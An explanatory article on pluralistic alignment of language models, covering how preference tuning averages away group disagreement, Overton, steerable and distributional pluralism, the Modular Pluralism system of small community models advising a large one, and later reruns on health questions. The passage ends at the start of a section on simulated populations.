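# Representing many groups' values in one AI model: modular pluralism, simulated populations and the problems of aggregation

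## What it means for one model to represent many people's values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. After its first training, the company that built it shapes its behaviour further so that people find its answers helpful and acceptable, a process researchers call alignment. People broadly agree on acceptable answers to many questions, but they disagree on others, such as whether an adult child owes a sick parent full-time care, whether a government should police social media, or whether a city should close streets to cars. One model answers such questions for millions of people with different values. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design an AI system that represents those differing values instead of a single averaged preference.

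Researchers have taken two main approaches. One pairs a large model with a pool of small models, each trained on the writing of a particular community, as in the 2024 system Modular Pluralism. The other replaces real people with model-generated simulations, and either uses their answers as guidance or trains on them. Both approaches first need a definition of what it means for a model to represent people, which the usual method of tuning a model does not provide.

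### Preference tuning and the average rater

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train the model on questions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Next they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer with a single number. Finally they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

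The second step rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The formula has no term for who is judging. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that it assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. When they don't, the fitted scores can be biased, and the tuned model can poorly suit the people it is meant for.

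In a hypothetical case, a woman asks whether she should leave her job to care for her father. Reply A urges her to leave, and reply B urges her to keep the job and pay for help. Of a hundred raters, sixty regard care as a family duty and choose A nine times in ten. The other forty prize independence and choose B nine times in ten. In the pooled data, A wins 58% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$ between the replies' reward scores. Fitted separately, the gap would be about 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second. The reward model therefore represents the hundred raters as weakly preferring A, although nobody in either group has that preference.

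The third step can make this worse. Developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution, which Liu and colleagues write out, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the tuned model produces A 58% of the time with $\tau = 1$, the same as the pooled vote, and 96% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$.

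Suppose we add a reply C, which lists some options and suggests a talk with the family. Each group picks its own favourite over C 65 times in 100, but picks C over the other group's favourite 83 times in 100. C then beats A in 54% of the pooled comparisons and B in 64%, so it gets the highest score of the three even though it is neither group's first choice. For many questions such a compromise is a good answer, but the score no longer shows that there were two groups or how large they were.

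Newer methods do not escape this by dropping the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts the language model straight from the recorded choices, keeps what *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls the same "single-reward statistical backbone". Numerical ratings bring a trouble of their own, since raters use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways. Pooling their scores, according to *PEBS* (2026), yields a reward model that fits the average rater and corresponds to no individual one. (There are formal results on what averaged rewards do to minorities, too.)

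RLHF is now only one part of companies' tuning, and some preference judgments come from models instead of people. According to Lambert, a human judgment costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent, but the mix of the two used to train the latest models is unknown. A reward model may therefore learn partly from another model's predictions of what people prefer.

### Three kinds of pluralism

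Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, connects this problem to an old dispute in philosophy. Value monists hold that all values reduce to one, which it would then be safe to maximise, while value pluralists hold that there are many values and that no single measure captures them all. According to Sorensen, tuning a model towards averaged preferences implicitly assumes monism.

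It is less obvious what a model should do instead, because "represent" has several meanings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three of them in *Position*, and most later work uses their terms. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. They imagine three positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access.

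Under *Overton pluralism*, one answer sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers to $x$, and an Overton-pluralistic model outputs all of them, $M(x) = W(x)$. On the streets question, it would give all three positions. A longer list isn't always better, because a model can add views that nobody holds. The threshold for agreement also matters. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition as an answer that the majority of the population would agree upon, which would exclude the minority's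 view on a question that splits 80 to 20.

*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully adopts a named perspective, group or value when asked. For every attribute $a$ in a permitted set $A$, the response $M(x,a)$ must be consistent with $a$. Under Wu and Bodhwani's condition, which is to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason about car-free streets consistently from that priority. A changed answer is weak evidence of this on its own, because the model may have replaced its default with a stereotype.

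*Distributional pluralism* concerns frequencies. The model gives each answer as often as a stated population $G$ does:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x).$$

In an example invented by Wu and Bodhwani, 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. The model should then produce those answers in those proportions over many runs. This is a natural goal for a model that stands in for survey respondents. People dispute whether it is sensible for an assistant that gives advice, since common opinions can be harmful.

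The three definitions can conflict. An Overton answer to the streets question always contains all three positions, while a distributional model outputs only one per run. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to satisfy every definition at once, and they recommend different definitions for different uses.

### Measuring the match

Distributional claims need a measure of how far apart two sets of answer shares are. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Take two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers and form their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$. Then

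$$d_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which of the two they report and which logarithm they use. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Natural logarithms make every distance about 17% smaller.

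Shetty and colleagues give the example of a population in which 80% oppose a cut in immigration and 20% support it. If a model answers 50/50, the midpoint between the two distributions is (0.65, 0.35). The KL divergences from the population and the model to that midpoint are about 0.078 and 0.068 bits. Their average is 0.073, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.27.

| Model's answers (oppose / support) | Distance from an 80/20 population, base 2 |
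|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.10 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.27 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.33 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.53 |

By this measure, a coin toss matches this population more closely than a model that always gives the majority's answer. The measure heavily penalises showing agreement where people disagree, so a model can score better without being more accurate about what most people think.

Real values sit in the same range. Sorensen and colleagues took 741 questions that international surveys had put to both Americans and Japanese, and the two countries' answers stood 0.26 apart. They then compared language models before and after tuning, reading each model's answer shares off the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. Llama 2, in its version with 13 billion parameters, was 0.37 from American answers before tuning and 0.53 after. Google's Gemma went from 0.36 to 0.52. So the tuned versions were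 about twice as far from Americans as the Japanese were. (The paper does not state the logarithm base, which matters for comparison with the table but not for comparisons within the study.)

Much of the change is that the answers became less varied after tuning. On entropy, a measure of how widely answers scatter, Americans scored 0.99, Llama 2 scored 1.19 before tuning, and the tuned version scored 0.51. The distance from Americans also depends on which answers the model favours. When the researchers shuffled the untuned model's answer labels, its entropy stayed the same but the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.51. A personality questionnaire gave an exception to the pattern, with the tuned GPT-3 model closer to people than the untuned one, at 0.44 against 0.60, although the researchers were unsure that one was a tuned version of the other. All of these models are small or old by today's standards,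 so the study is better evidence that tuning can narrow a model's answers than of what current tuning does.

### Whose judgments define success

Every distance in the last few paragraphs is measured from some group of people. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this group is hard to choose for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, asking "who is the target distribution?" Wu and Bodhwani say anyone claiming pluralism must specify both what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments define success. Those people are the reference population, which may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over sixty. These are different targets even when one survey supplies all the data.

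In March 2025 the Ville de Paris (2025), the city government, asked voters whether they were for or against greening and pedestrianising 500 more streets. Reuters' *Paris residents vote in favour of making 500 more streets pedestrian* (2025) reports that 65.96% voted for and 34.04% against, on a turnout of 4.06%. A model that answers yes to this question 66% of the time represents the 56,489 people who took part, rather than Parisians as a whole or even the nearly 1.4 million on the electoral roll. Before the vote, the polling company OpinionWay put the same question to a sample of registered voters and found 56% for, 31% against and 13% who would abstain, spoil their ballot or could not say. Without that last group, the poll gives 64% for and 36% against, close to the official result, but the model then has no answer for about one registered voter in eight.

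The districts differ far more. The 10th arrondissement voted 82.95% in favour and the 16th voted 73.48% against, according to Future Transport News' *Paris votes to pedestrianise 500 streets* (2025). On the base-2 scale, the two are 0.50 apart. A model that matched the citywide vote exactly would be at distance 0.17 from the 10th and 0.34 from the 16th. It would therefore match the 16th slightly less closely than a flat "oppose" matches the 80/20 population in the table.

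The arithmetic behind this is simple. For groups $g$ that do not overlap and together include everyone, the overall shares are a weighted sum,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g),$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. Many different sets of group answers add up to the same total. Wu and Bodhwani construct an extreme case with two groups of equal size, one of which prefers an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the total exactly right, at distance zero, while it sits 0.53 from each group. They offer this as a mathematical possibility, not as something they observed. It is enough to show that a good score for a whole population is no evidence about its parts.

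Dividing a population into finer groups leaves fewer respondents in each and makes the target less certain. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 properly defined a target by specifying both a kind of pluralism and a reference population grounded in data from real people. None of those 29 tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

### Personalisation and consensus-seeking

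Personalisation serves one user. An assistant that has learned that a particular Parisian uses a wheelchair might mention drop-off points when she asks about car-free streets, and it succeeds if the answer suits her. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a related but separate problem. A system could please every user and still misrepresent how opinion in Paris divides, and a model that matched the citywide shares perfectly would give many individuals an answer they reject. Steerable pluralism comes closest to personalisation, because both adapt to a condition. But when the condition names a group, judging whether the model got the group right takes evidence from the group's members, not just one user's approval.

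Consensus-seeking looks for a statement that most people can accept. Sorensen and colleagues mention two examples. A DeepMind project trained a language model to write consensus statements, which participants preferred to any single statement by a human, and Twitter's Community Notes relies on agreement between users who often disagree. On the streets question, such a system might well settle on expansion with exemptions, although only 30% put that first in the invented split. A council that has to pass one plan may want such a statement, but it would not learn from it that half the residents wanted to go further and a fifth wanted no change. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani ask developers who combine consensus-seeking with representing the range of views to report any loss of coverage or accuracy in the shares alongside the gain in agreement.

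## Modular Pluralism: small community models that advise a larger one

Retraining a model on data from many groups could help it represent them, but this is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it when the model is a commercial product that they can only send questions to. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposed leaving the large model unchanged and adding several small models, each trained further on text from one community. The small models comment on a question before the large model answers it. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, one for each kind of pluralism. If a community is missing, somebody can train another small model and add it without changing the rest.

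### Building the pool

The community models all start as copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. Feng and colleagues trained six copies further, each on a different collection of text. Three collections come from American news media, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. The other three come from social media, mainly Reddit forums, with the same political split.

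The training is the next-word prediction that produces any language model. For a collection $D_i$, it adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D_i}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which makes each word $x_t$ of the community's text more probable given the words before it. The researchers used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They made a single pass through the text at a low learning rate, so this was a light adjustment.

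A model trained this way learns how a community's texts read, which is not the same as what the community's members value. The people who write right-leaning news, those who read it and those who post on right-leaning forums are different groups, and the training text doesn't show how any of them would answer a survey. The pool therefore has no clear reference population of its own.

### One query in three modes

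Given a user's query $q$, each of $k$ community models $c_1, \dots, c_k$ writes a comment $m_i = c_i(q)$. By default $k$ is six. One of the paper's examples is the query "taking down 4chan", an anonymous discussion board known for harassment and conspiracy theories. One community model wrote that the owners of a private platform may remove what they like. Another wrote that a takedown would violate the principles of free speech. A third wrote that it could backfire by pushing users to better hidden places, and a fourth that the relevant authorities should decide by legal procedure.

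In Overton mode the large model receives the query and all the comments at once:

$$\text{response} = \mathrm{LLM}(q \mid \{m_1,\dots,m_k\}).$$

The large model is instructed to comment on the situation with the help of the passages, so it works as a summariser. Its answer about 4chan described a takedown as a possible step against harmful content, then raised free speech, the discretion of private platforms and the risk of driving users to less regulated sites.

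In steerable mode the user also names an attribute $a$, such as a value or a social group. The large model picks the comment that best reflects it and answers with only that comment in view:

$$m = \mathrm{select}(\{m_1,\dots,m_k\} \mid \mathrm{LLM}, q, a), \qquad \text{response} = \mathrm{LLM}(q \mid m, a).$$

The paper gives only the Overton answer to the 4chan query, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. If the user asked for the view of someone who puts free speech first, the large model would presumably pick the comment that describes a takedown as a violation of free speech and answer against the takedown.

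In distributional mode the large model answers a multiple-choice question once per comment. The system records the probabilities $d_i$ that it gives to the options each time, and averages them with weights $w_i$ that add up to one:

$$d_i = \mathrm{LLM}(q \mid m_i), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i.$$

Suppose the question is whether to take the site down, and the probability of "yes" after each of the six comments is 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. Weighting the comments equally gives a 47% probability of "yes". If the community behind the third comment made up half of the population and the others a tenth each, weighting by population would give 32%.

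The weights are meant to reflect the make-up of the population. Feng and colleagues give the example of using the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. In the appendix, however, they state that they kept the weights uniform by default, so each community model counts for one-sixth whether the system is estimating opinion in the United States, Japan or Nigeria. Only the prompt changes between countries, to specify where the large model is from.

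The community models never vote in this scheme. Each $d_i$ is the large model's own answer after it has read something, and averaging several such answers helps even if the readings have nothing to do with any community. This follows from the convexity of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance). For any target distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}\Big(\sum_i w_i d_i,\; p\Big) \le \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{JSD}(d_i, p).$$

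So the averaged answer cannot be further from the target than the separate answers are on average. Tuned models should gain most, because they tend to be too sure of one option, and averaging several confident answers that disagree gives a more spread-out distribution. Consistent with this, the entropy of the tuned ChatGPT on American survey questions rose from 0.40 to 0.71 when it used the community models, while the entropy of its untuned counterpart stayed at about 1.07. Part of any improvement in distributional mode may therefore come from spreading the answers out. A fair control would be six comments from a Mistral model with no community training.

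The extra computation is modest if the large model is very large. The pool used by Feng and colleagues has 42 billion parameters, which is 10.4% of the 405 billion in the largest Llama 3 model, their stand-in for GPT-4. This comparison leaves out the large model's own extra work, since distributional mode requires six passes instead of one. Distributional mode also needs the large model's answer probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

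### The original tests

Feng and colleagues tested the system with tuned and untuned versions of six large models: Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma with 7 billion, and ChatGPT. They compared it with the large model alone, the large model instructed to reflect diverse values, and a "mixture of experts", in which the large model first selects one community model and then receives only that model's comment.

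There were six tasks, drawn from four datasets. On five of them the paper has exact figures for the tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters:

| Task | Material | Large model alone | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant values an answer covers | 3,132 situations | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| Correct stance of a named value | 21,840 value–situation pairs | 21.0% | 52.2% |
| Most common answer of a named social group | 22,378 survey questions | 44.8% | 50.8% |
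| Distance from the target on moral dilemmas | Clear and ambiguous scenarios | 0.345 | 0.238 |
| Distance from national opinion | 28,763 survey questions | 0.322 | 0.286 |

The coverage score needs some explanation, because most of the later dispute turns on it. A dataset called Value Kaleidoscope lists the values at stake in each situation, with a sentence or so explaining how each one bears on it. A classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies another then compares every sentence $s_j$ of the model's answer with every explanation $e_v$. A value counts as covered if at least one sentence implies its explanation, so for a situation with the set of values $V_q$,

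$$\text{coverage}(q) = \frac{1}{|V_q|}\sum_{v \in V_q} \max_j \mathbf{1}[\,s_j \Rightarrow e_v\,].$$

With tuned models, the system covered 27.8% more values in relative terms than its strongest rival on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 50.3% more on ChatGPT. The absolute level depends heavily on the classifier. The same ChatGPT set-up covered 29% of values according to one classifier and 55% according to another, although the system came first under both. On the smallest tuned Llama 2, however, coverage fell from 16.8% to 15.0%, and on the untuned Gemma the simple instruction did better, at 28.7% against 26.7%. The larger Llama 2 models probably gained so much more than the smallest because a summariser has to follow instructions and handle six passages at once.

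Five people also chose which answer in each of 100 pairs from ChatGPT better reflected pluralistic values, and GPT-4 did the same for 600 pairs. Both preferred the answers written with community models. These answers led those from the next-best method, the simple instruction, by 16.5% with one kind of judge and 45.8% with the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure comes from the people and which from GPT-4.

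In the test of steering towards a value, the large model had to decide whether a value such as free speech supports the action in a situation, opposes it or could do either. The gain for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is misleadingly large because the model hardly worked without the community models. It scored 33.0% with all three classes weighted equally, and a model that always gives the same answer would score 33.3%. ChatGPT, the better test, got 60.0% right on its own, 65.9% with the added instruction and 73.0% with the community models.

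Steering towards a social group brought smaller gains. The researchers told the model, for example, which party or religion it belonged to, and checked whether its most probable answer matched that group's most common answer. ChatGPT's match rate rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. Across models, the average improvement over the strongest competing method was 8.9%. The largest improvement, 12.8%, was for political party, the one attribute that the training text was chosen to vary.

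Each moral dilemma offers two actions. The target puts all the probability on the right choice when it is clear and splits it 50/50 when the case is ambiguous. The researchers set these targets themselves rather than polling a population. Tuned models are good at clear cases and overconfident on ambiguous ones, and averaging over comments mostly brings them closer to the target on ambiguous cases but moves them further from it on clear ones. On the tuned Llama 3, the distance from the target fell from 0.393 to 0.329 for ambiguous cases and rose from 0.012 to 0.024 for clear ones. Overall distance was on average 16.1% lower than the strongest rival's.

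The average distance from national opinion fell by 14.9%. The gain was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. These country figures match a comparison with the large model on its own. The same comparison over all countries gives about 20%, so the 14.9% seems to use a stronger baseline. With the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Nigerian opinion rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to American training text, which is plausible. The uneven results raise a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

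### How much of the comments reaches the answer

The system only works as intended if the large model uses what the community models write. To check this in Overton mode, Feng and colleagues counted a comment as present if it implied at least one sentence of the final answer. A comment can run to several hundred words, so the test is easy to pass. On average, 51.2% of comments passed, which means that about three of the six had no detectable presence in a typical answer. Comments from the social-media models passed more often than those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%). Pass rates did not differ significantly between the left, centre and right models.

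In the other direction, 33.8% of the sentences in the final answers followed from none of the comments. The large model had added them. These additions can improve an answer. When the query was about putting an injured animal out of its misery, the six comments were much alike. Most called euthanasia compassionate when an animal cannot recover, and several left the decision to vets or other professionals. The large model added the view of people who believe that every creature has a right to live and that humans should not decide when an animal dies. But an answer like this doesn't show that any community in the pool holds that view, and a user could not tell which sentences were based on a community's text.

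Feng and colleagues also tested the claim that the pool is easy to repair. They trained more community models, one per continent, on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance to opinion in Japan and India by 5.2% on average. Adding the African model instead reduced the distance to opinion in Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The match for other countries stayed about the same. These improvements are modest, as one would expect when the added model has one of seven equal votes.

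Replacing the six political models with cultural ones worsened ChatGPT's match to American survey groups from 0.35 to 0.48, on a score where lower is better. A pool with both kinds did best on the other tasks and raised ChatGPT's coverage of values from 29% to 38%, but it did worse on the American questions than the political models alone. When all models have equal weight, the choice of which to include determines how much each group counts. The researchers acknowledge that because adding a model is easy, someone could train one on hateful forums and plug it in.

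### The same pool on health questions

A year later, *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same community models on health, where culture and religion often divide people. Its benchmark has 13,601 situations, such as abstaining from vaccination, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. The researchers built it by filtering existing datasets, including three of the four that Feng's team had used, so it is largely the health-related part of the earlier material. Human raters who checked a tenth of it agreed that about 80% concerned health. The researchers added two Qwen2.5 models to the original six large models and used the same coverage classifier.

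The ranking reversed, with the tuned ChatGPT covering 26.7% of the relevant values by itself, 32.2% when one added sentence in the prompt told it to reflect diverse values and perspectives, and 18.1% with the six community models. Shetty and colleagues write that both the instruction and the large model alone beat Modular Pluralism on all eight models, tuned and untuned, but their table has exceptions. On the untuned Llama 3, the community models came first, with 20.0% against 16.0% for the instruction, and on the untuned ChatGPT they beat the instruction by 18.5% to 17.4%. The instruction did better in the other 14 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with tuned models, which are the ones people use.

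Length explains some of this, because a longer answer has more sentences that might imply a value. ChatGPT averaged 11.6 sentences when it followed the instruction and 5.2 when it summarised the comments. A summary may also pack several arguments into one sentence, which the classifier handles less well. But length does not explain all of it. On the smallest Llama 2, the summaries of six comments and the mixture-of-experts answers, which drew on a single comment, both averaged 7.1 sentences, yet the summaries covered 15.4% of values and the mixture-of-experts answers covered 19.6%. Human judges also preferred the instruction's answers to the summaries more often than the reverse.

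To find the cause, Shetty and colleagues looked at individual cases. For "donating a kidney when I have only one", the instruction produced an answer that mentioned cultural and religious beliefs. Neither the summary nor any of the six comments mentioned religious belief or personal autonomy. The researchers concluded that the community models' comments were the problem.

Their own figures suggest that the summarising was at least as much to blame. Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the relevant values, compared with 40.6% for the best tuned model given the instruction, although the comments' figure is inflated because six comments are much longer than one answer. The final answers covered only 15% to 25%, even though the large model could add its own ideas. More than half of the values in the comments must therefore have been lost, or nearly half in the best case. The researchers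 note that the large model favours comments according to their position in the list.

Steerable mode also did badly. When deciding whether a value supports or opposes an action, the tuned ChatGPT scored 69.8% with the instruction and 47.0% with the community models. On general situations, Feng's team had found 65.9% with the instruction and 73.0% with the community models.

Modular Pluralism did better in distributional mode. The community models brought all eight tuned models closer to the targets for moral dilemmas, and seven of the eight closer to the results of opinion polls. ChatGPT's distance from the polls fell from 0.374 to 0.274. The added instruction helped less in this mode, and Modular Pluralism beat it on six of the eight models for polls, but only four for dilemmas. On each task, however, seven of the eight untuned models came closer to the targets alone than their tuned counterparts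 did with six advisers. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from restoring the spread of answers that tuning removed.

The original figures may also not reproduce well. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) reran Modular Pluralism on its own general datasets with the 13-billion Llama 2. They got 22.2% coverage, where Feng's team had reported 29.4%, and 34.5% steering accuracy, also well below the published results. On the distributional tasks, the distance was 0.56, about twice the original values. They used only the first 1,000 cases for steering and distributions, which may explain part of the gap, but the coverage test used nearly the full set of situations. With the same model, coverage on health was 14.8%, so about half of the drop from the original 29.4% had already appeared on the general datasets.

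### Replacing the political models

A defender of the design could reply that political news and Reddit threads contain little about kidney donation, so community models trained on them are the wrong ones for health questions. On this view, the architecture is sound but needs better-trained advisers.

Shetty and colleagues first tested this by swapping in the cultural community models, which raised coverage only a little, from 15.2% to 17.6% on the smallest Llama 2 and by less on two other models. Using a large model that specialised in mental health lowered it to 12.0%. They then dropped the community training. They wrote descriptions of 60 health-related roles, such as a community health worker or a patient, had GPT-4o choose the six most relevant for each situation, and had an ordinary Mistral model comment in those roles. The six comments together covered 44.2% of values, slightly less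 than the 47.8% from the political models, and ten roles brought this to 49.4%. Making the advisers more relevant to health therefore did not make their comments cover noticeably more. Community training also added at most a few points of coverage over a short role description, which requires no training.

Two later systems kept the structure of advisers and a large model but changed the advisers. In EthosAgents, by Zhong and colleagues, a reasoning model invents six personas for each situation. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty to stress, an emotion and a role such as patient or public health official. A small model then writes a moral comment of about 180 words from each persona's point of view, and the large model combines the comments in the same three modes as before.

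VISPA, the system in Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, works with values instead of people. It starts from a list of 31, including security, tradition, fairness, karma and honour. A classifier scores how relevant each value is to the query and keeps the top six. The system then produces one comment per value by changing the internal activity of a small model while it writes. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers inside the model at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$, and $v_{V,\ell}$ is a direction that separates text expressing value $V$ from text opposing it, the system computes

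$$\hat h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \lambda_V\, v_{V,\ell}.$$

The researchers find the direction from pairs of texts that describe the same scenario and differ only in their stance on the value. By default, the strength $\lambda_V$ is the smallest at which a separate classifier detects the value with high confidence.

Neither paper includes the simple instruction among its baselines, which is a serious omission given how well it had done. Both use the health benchmark and take over its published results for the older methods, so one can put the missing column back in. The figures are the percentage of relevant values covered, for tuned models:

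| Large model | Alone | Added instruction | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
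| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Average | 26.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 36.4 |

EthosAgents beats Modular Pluralism on all seven models but beats the instruction on only three. One of those three is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 25.5% for the larger Qwen model. VISPA beats the instruction on all seven, by two to thirteen points, so advisers can evidently help on health questions.

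It is less clear that the values chosen for each situation help because they are relevant. Zheng and colleagues also tested VISPA with six random values and, separately, with a fixed set of ten general values from psychology, such as power, security and benevolence, which have no connection to health. Across six large models, average coverage was 34.7% with random values, 36.3% with the fixed ten and 36.7% with the chosen values. The choice made more difference in distributional mode, where the average distance was 0.27 with random values, 0.25 with fixed ones and 0.23 with chosen ones.

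EthosAgents has a similar result. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single persona gave 38.0% coverage, more than the instruction did, and going from one persona to six added only six points. If the gain came mainly from having many perspectives, one would expect the first persona to account for much less of it.

A likelier explanation is that both newer systems write comments that argue openly from a named value, while a model trained on news writes general paragraphs about the topic. Personas in EthosAgents are instructed to include core moral values and specific rights or duties, and the benchmark's answer key consists of values, rights and duties. Stating values improves the score and may improve the answers, but it brings them no closer to what any actual community thinks. So the defender's reply is only partly right. The political pool was a poor choice for health, but the remedy that worked was having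 advisers state values explicitly, which didn't require collecting text from patients or religious communities.

Results in the other two modes are more mixed. Zhong and colleagues describe EthosAgents as the most accurate at steering on almost all models, yet in their detailed results the large model alone wins 11 of 14 comparisons. On all seven models, EthosAgents matched opinion polls better than Modular Pluralism did, but matched the targets for moral dilemmas less well. VISPA was also closer to the polls than Modular Pluralism on every model, sometimes by a small margin.

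### Newer large models

The large models in the 2024 tests are now old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5. Newer models follow instructions better, which could help them summarise comments faithfully, but could also leave them with less need of advice from a small model. Zheng and colleagues reran Modular Pluralism on the health benchmark with two models from 2025:

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B alone | With community models | Qwen3 8B alone | With community models |
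|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered | 32.4% | 19.7% | 23.0% | 25.6% |
| Steering to a value | 72.5% | 46.2% | 57.1% | 40.4% |
| Steering to a social group | 60.6% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 48.1% |
| Distance, moral dilemmas | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| Distance, opinion polls | 0.386 | 0.275 | 0.349 | 0.287 |

Accuracy drops most on steering, where it is 14 to 26 points below that of the large model alone. This is probably because a current model can already infer much of what a given value implies, and the system adds to its input a comment from a weaker model that may be unrelated to that value. If a user asks for a Buddhist view of organ donation, even the best of six comments from models based on American political media is a poor guide. VISPA also scored below the large model alone in three of the four steering comparisons with these models, so the problem is not limited to political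 advisers.

Distributional mode improved the match in all four comparisons. Because it corrects overconfidence, it should keep helping as long as companies tune their models to give narrow answers.

The evidence on coverage conflicts. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained to write pluralistic answers without advisers. It beat a version of Modular Pluralism that used Qwen3 14B as the summariser by 19.1%. It also beat two larger models that were only prompted, GPT-OSS 20B by 37.4% and Qwen3 8B by 71.1%. These figures imply that Modular Pluralism outscored the two prompted models by roughly 15% and 44%, the opposite of the usual result on health. The systems use different large models, so the results don't cleanly compare advisers with prompting, but they are evidence against the idea that a prompt always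 covers more.

All of these reruns use fairly small open models, much less capable than the assistants most people were using by late 2026. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that six comments from seven-billion-parameter models may not add any view that such an assistant would leave out when simply asked for the range of opinion, and this would be the first thing to check.

Later work has mostly moved away from a fixed pool of trained community models. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) builds its perspectives from personas and reports that, on four large models, its distance from survey answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's. Simulation-augmented generation replaces the pool with simulated people chosen for each question.

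## How a simulated population is built

A simulated population is a set of model-generated stand-ins for people, and it aims to answer questions as a real population would. In Modular Pluralism the units were communities, each with a model of its own. Here the units are individual people, and a single large model usually plays all of them. A researcher gives the model a description of one person, asks the question, and then does the same with the next description. With descriptions $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the answer shares are

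$$S(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_M(y \mid x, z_i).$$

This formula counts everyone equally, so a group's share of the simulated population plays the same role as a model's weight in a pool of community models. If 30% of a city's adults are over sixty, about 300 of 1,000 simulated residents should be too. A simulated population therefore has a specific reference population, which the six political models lacked. It can still misrepresent that population if the simulated individuals are inaccurate or the mix is wrong.

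### The material for a simulated person

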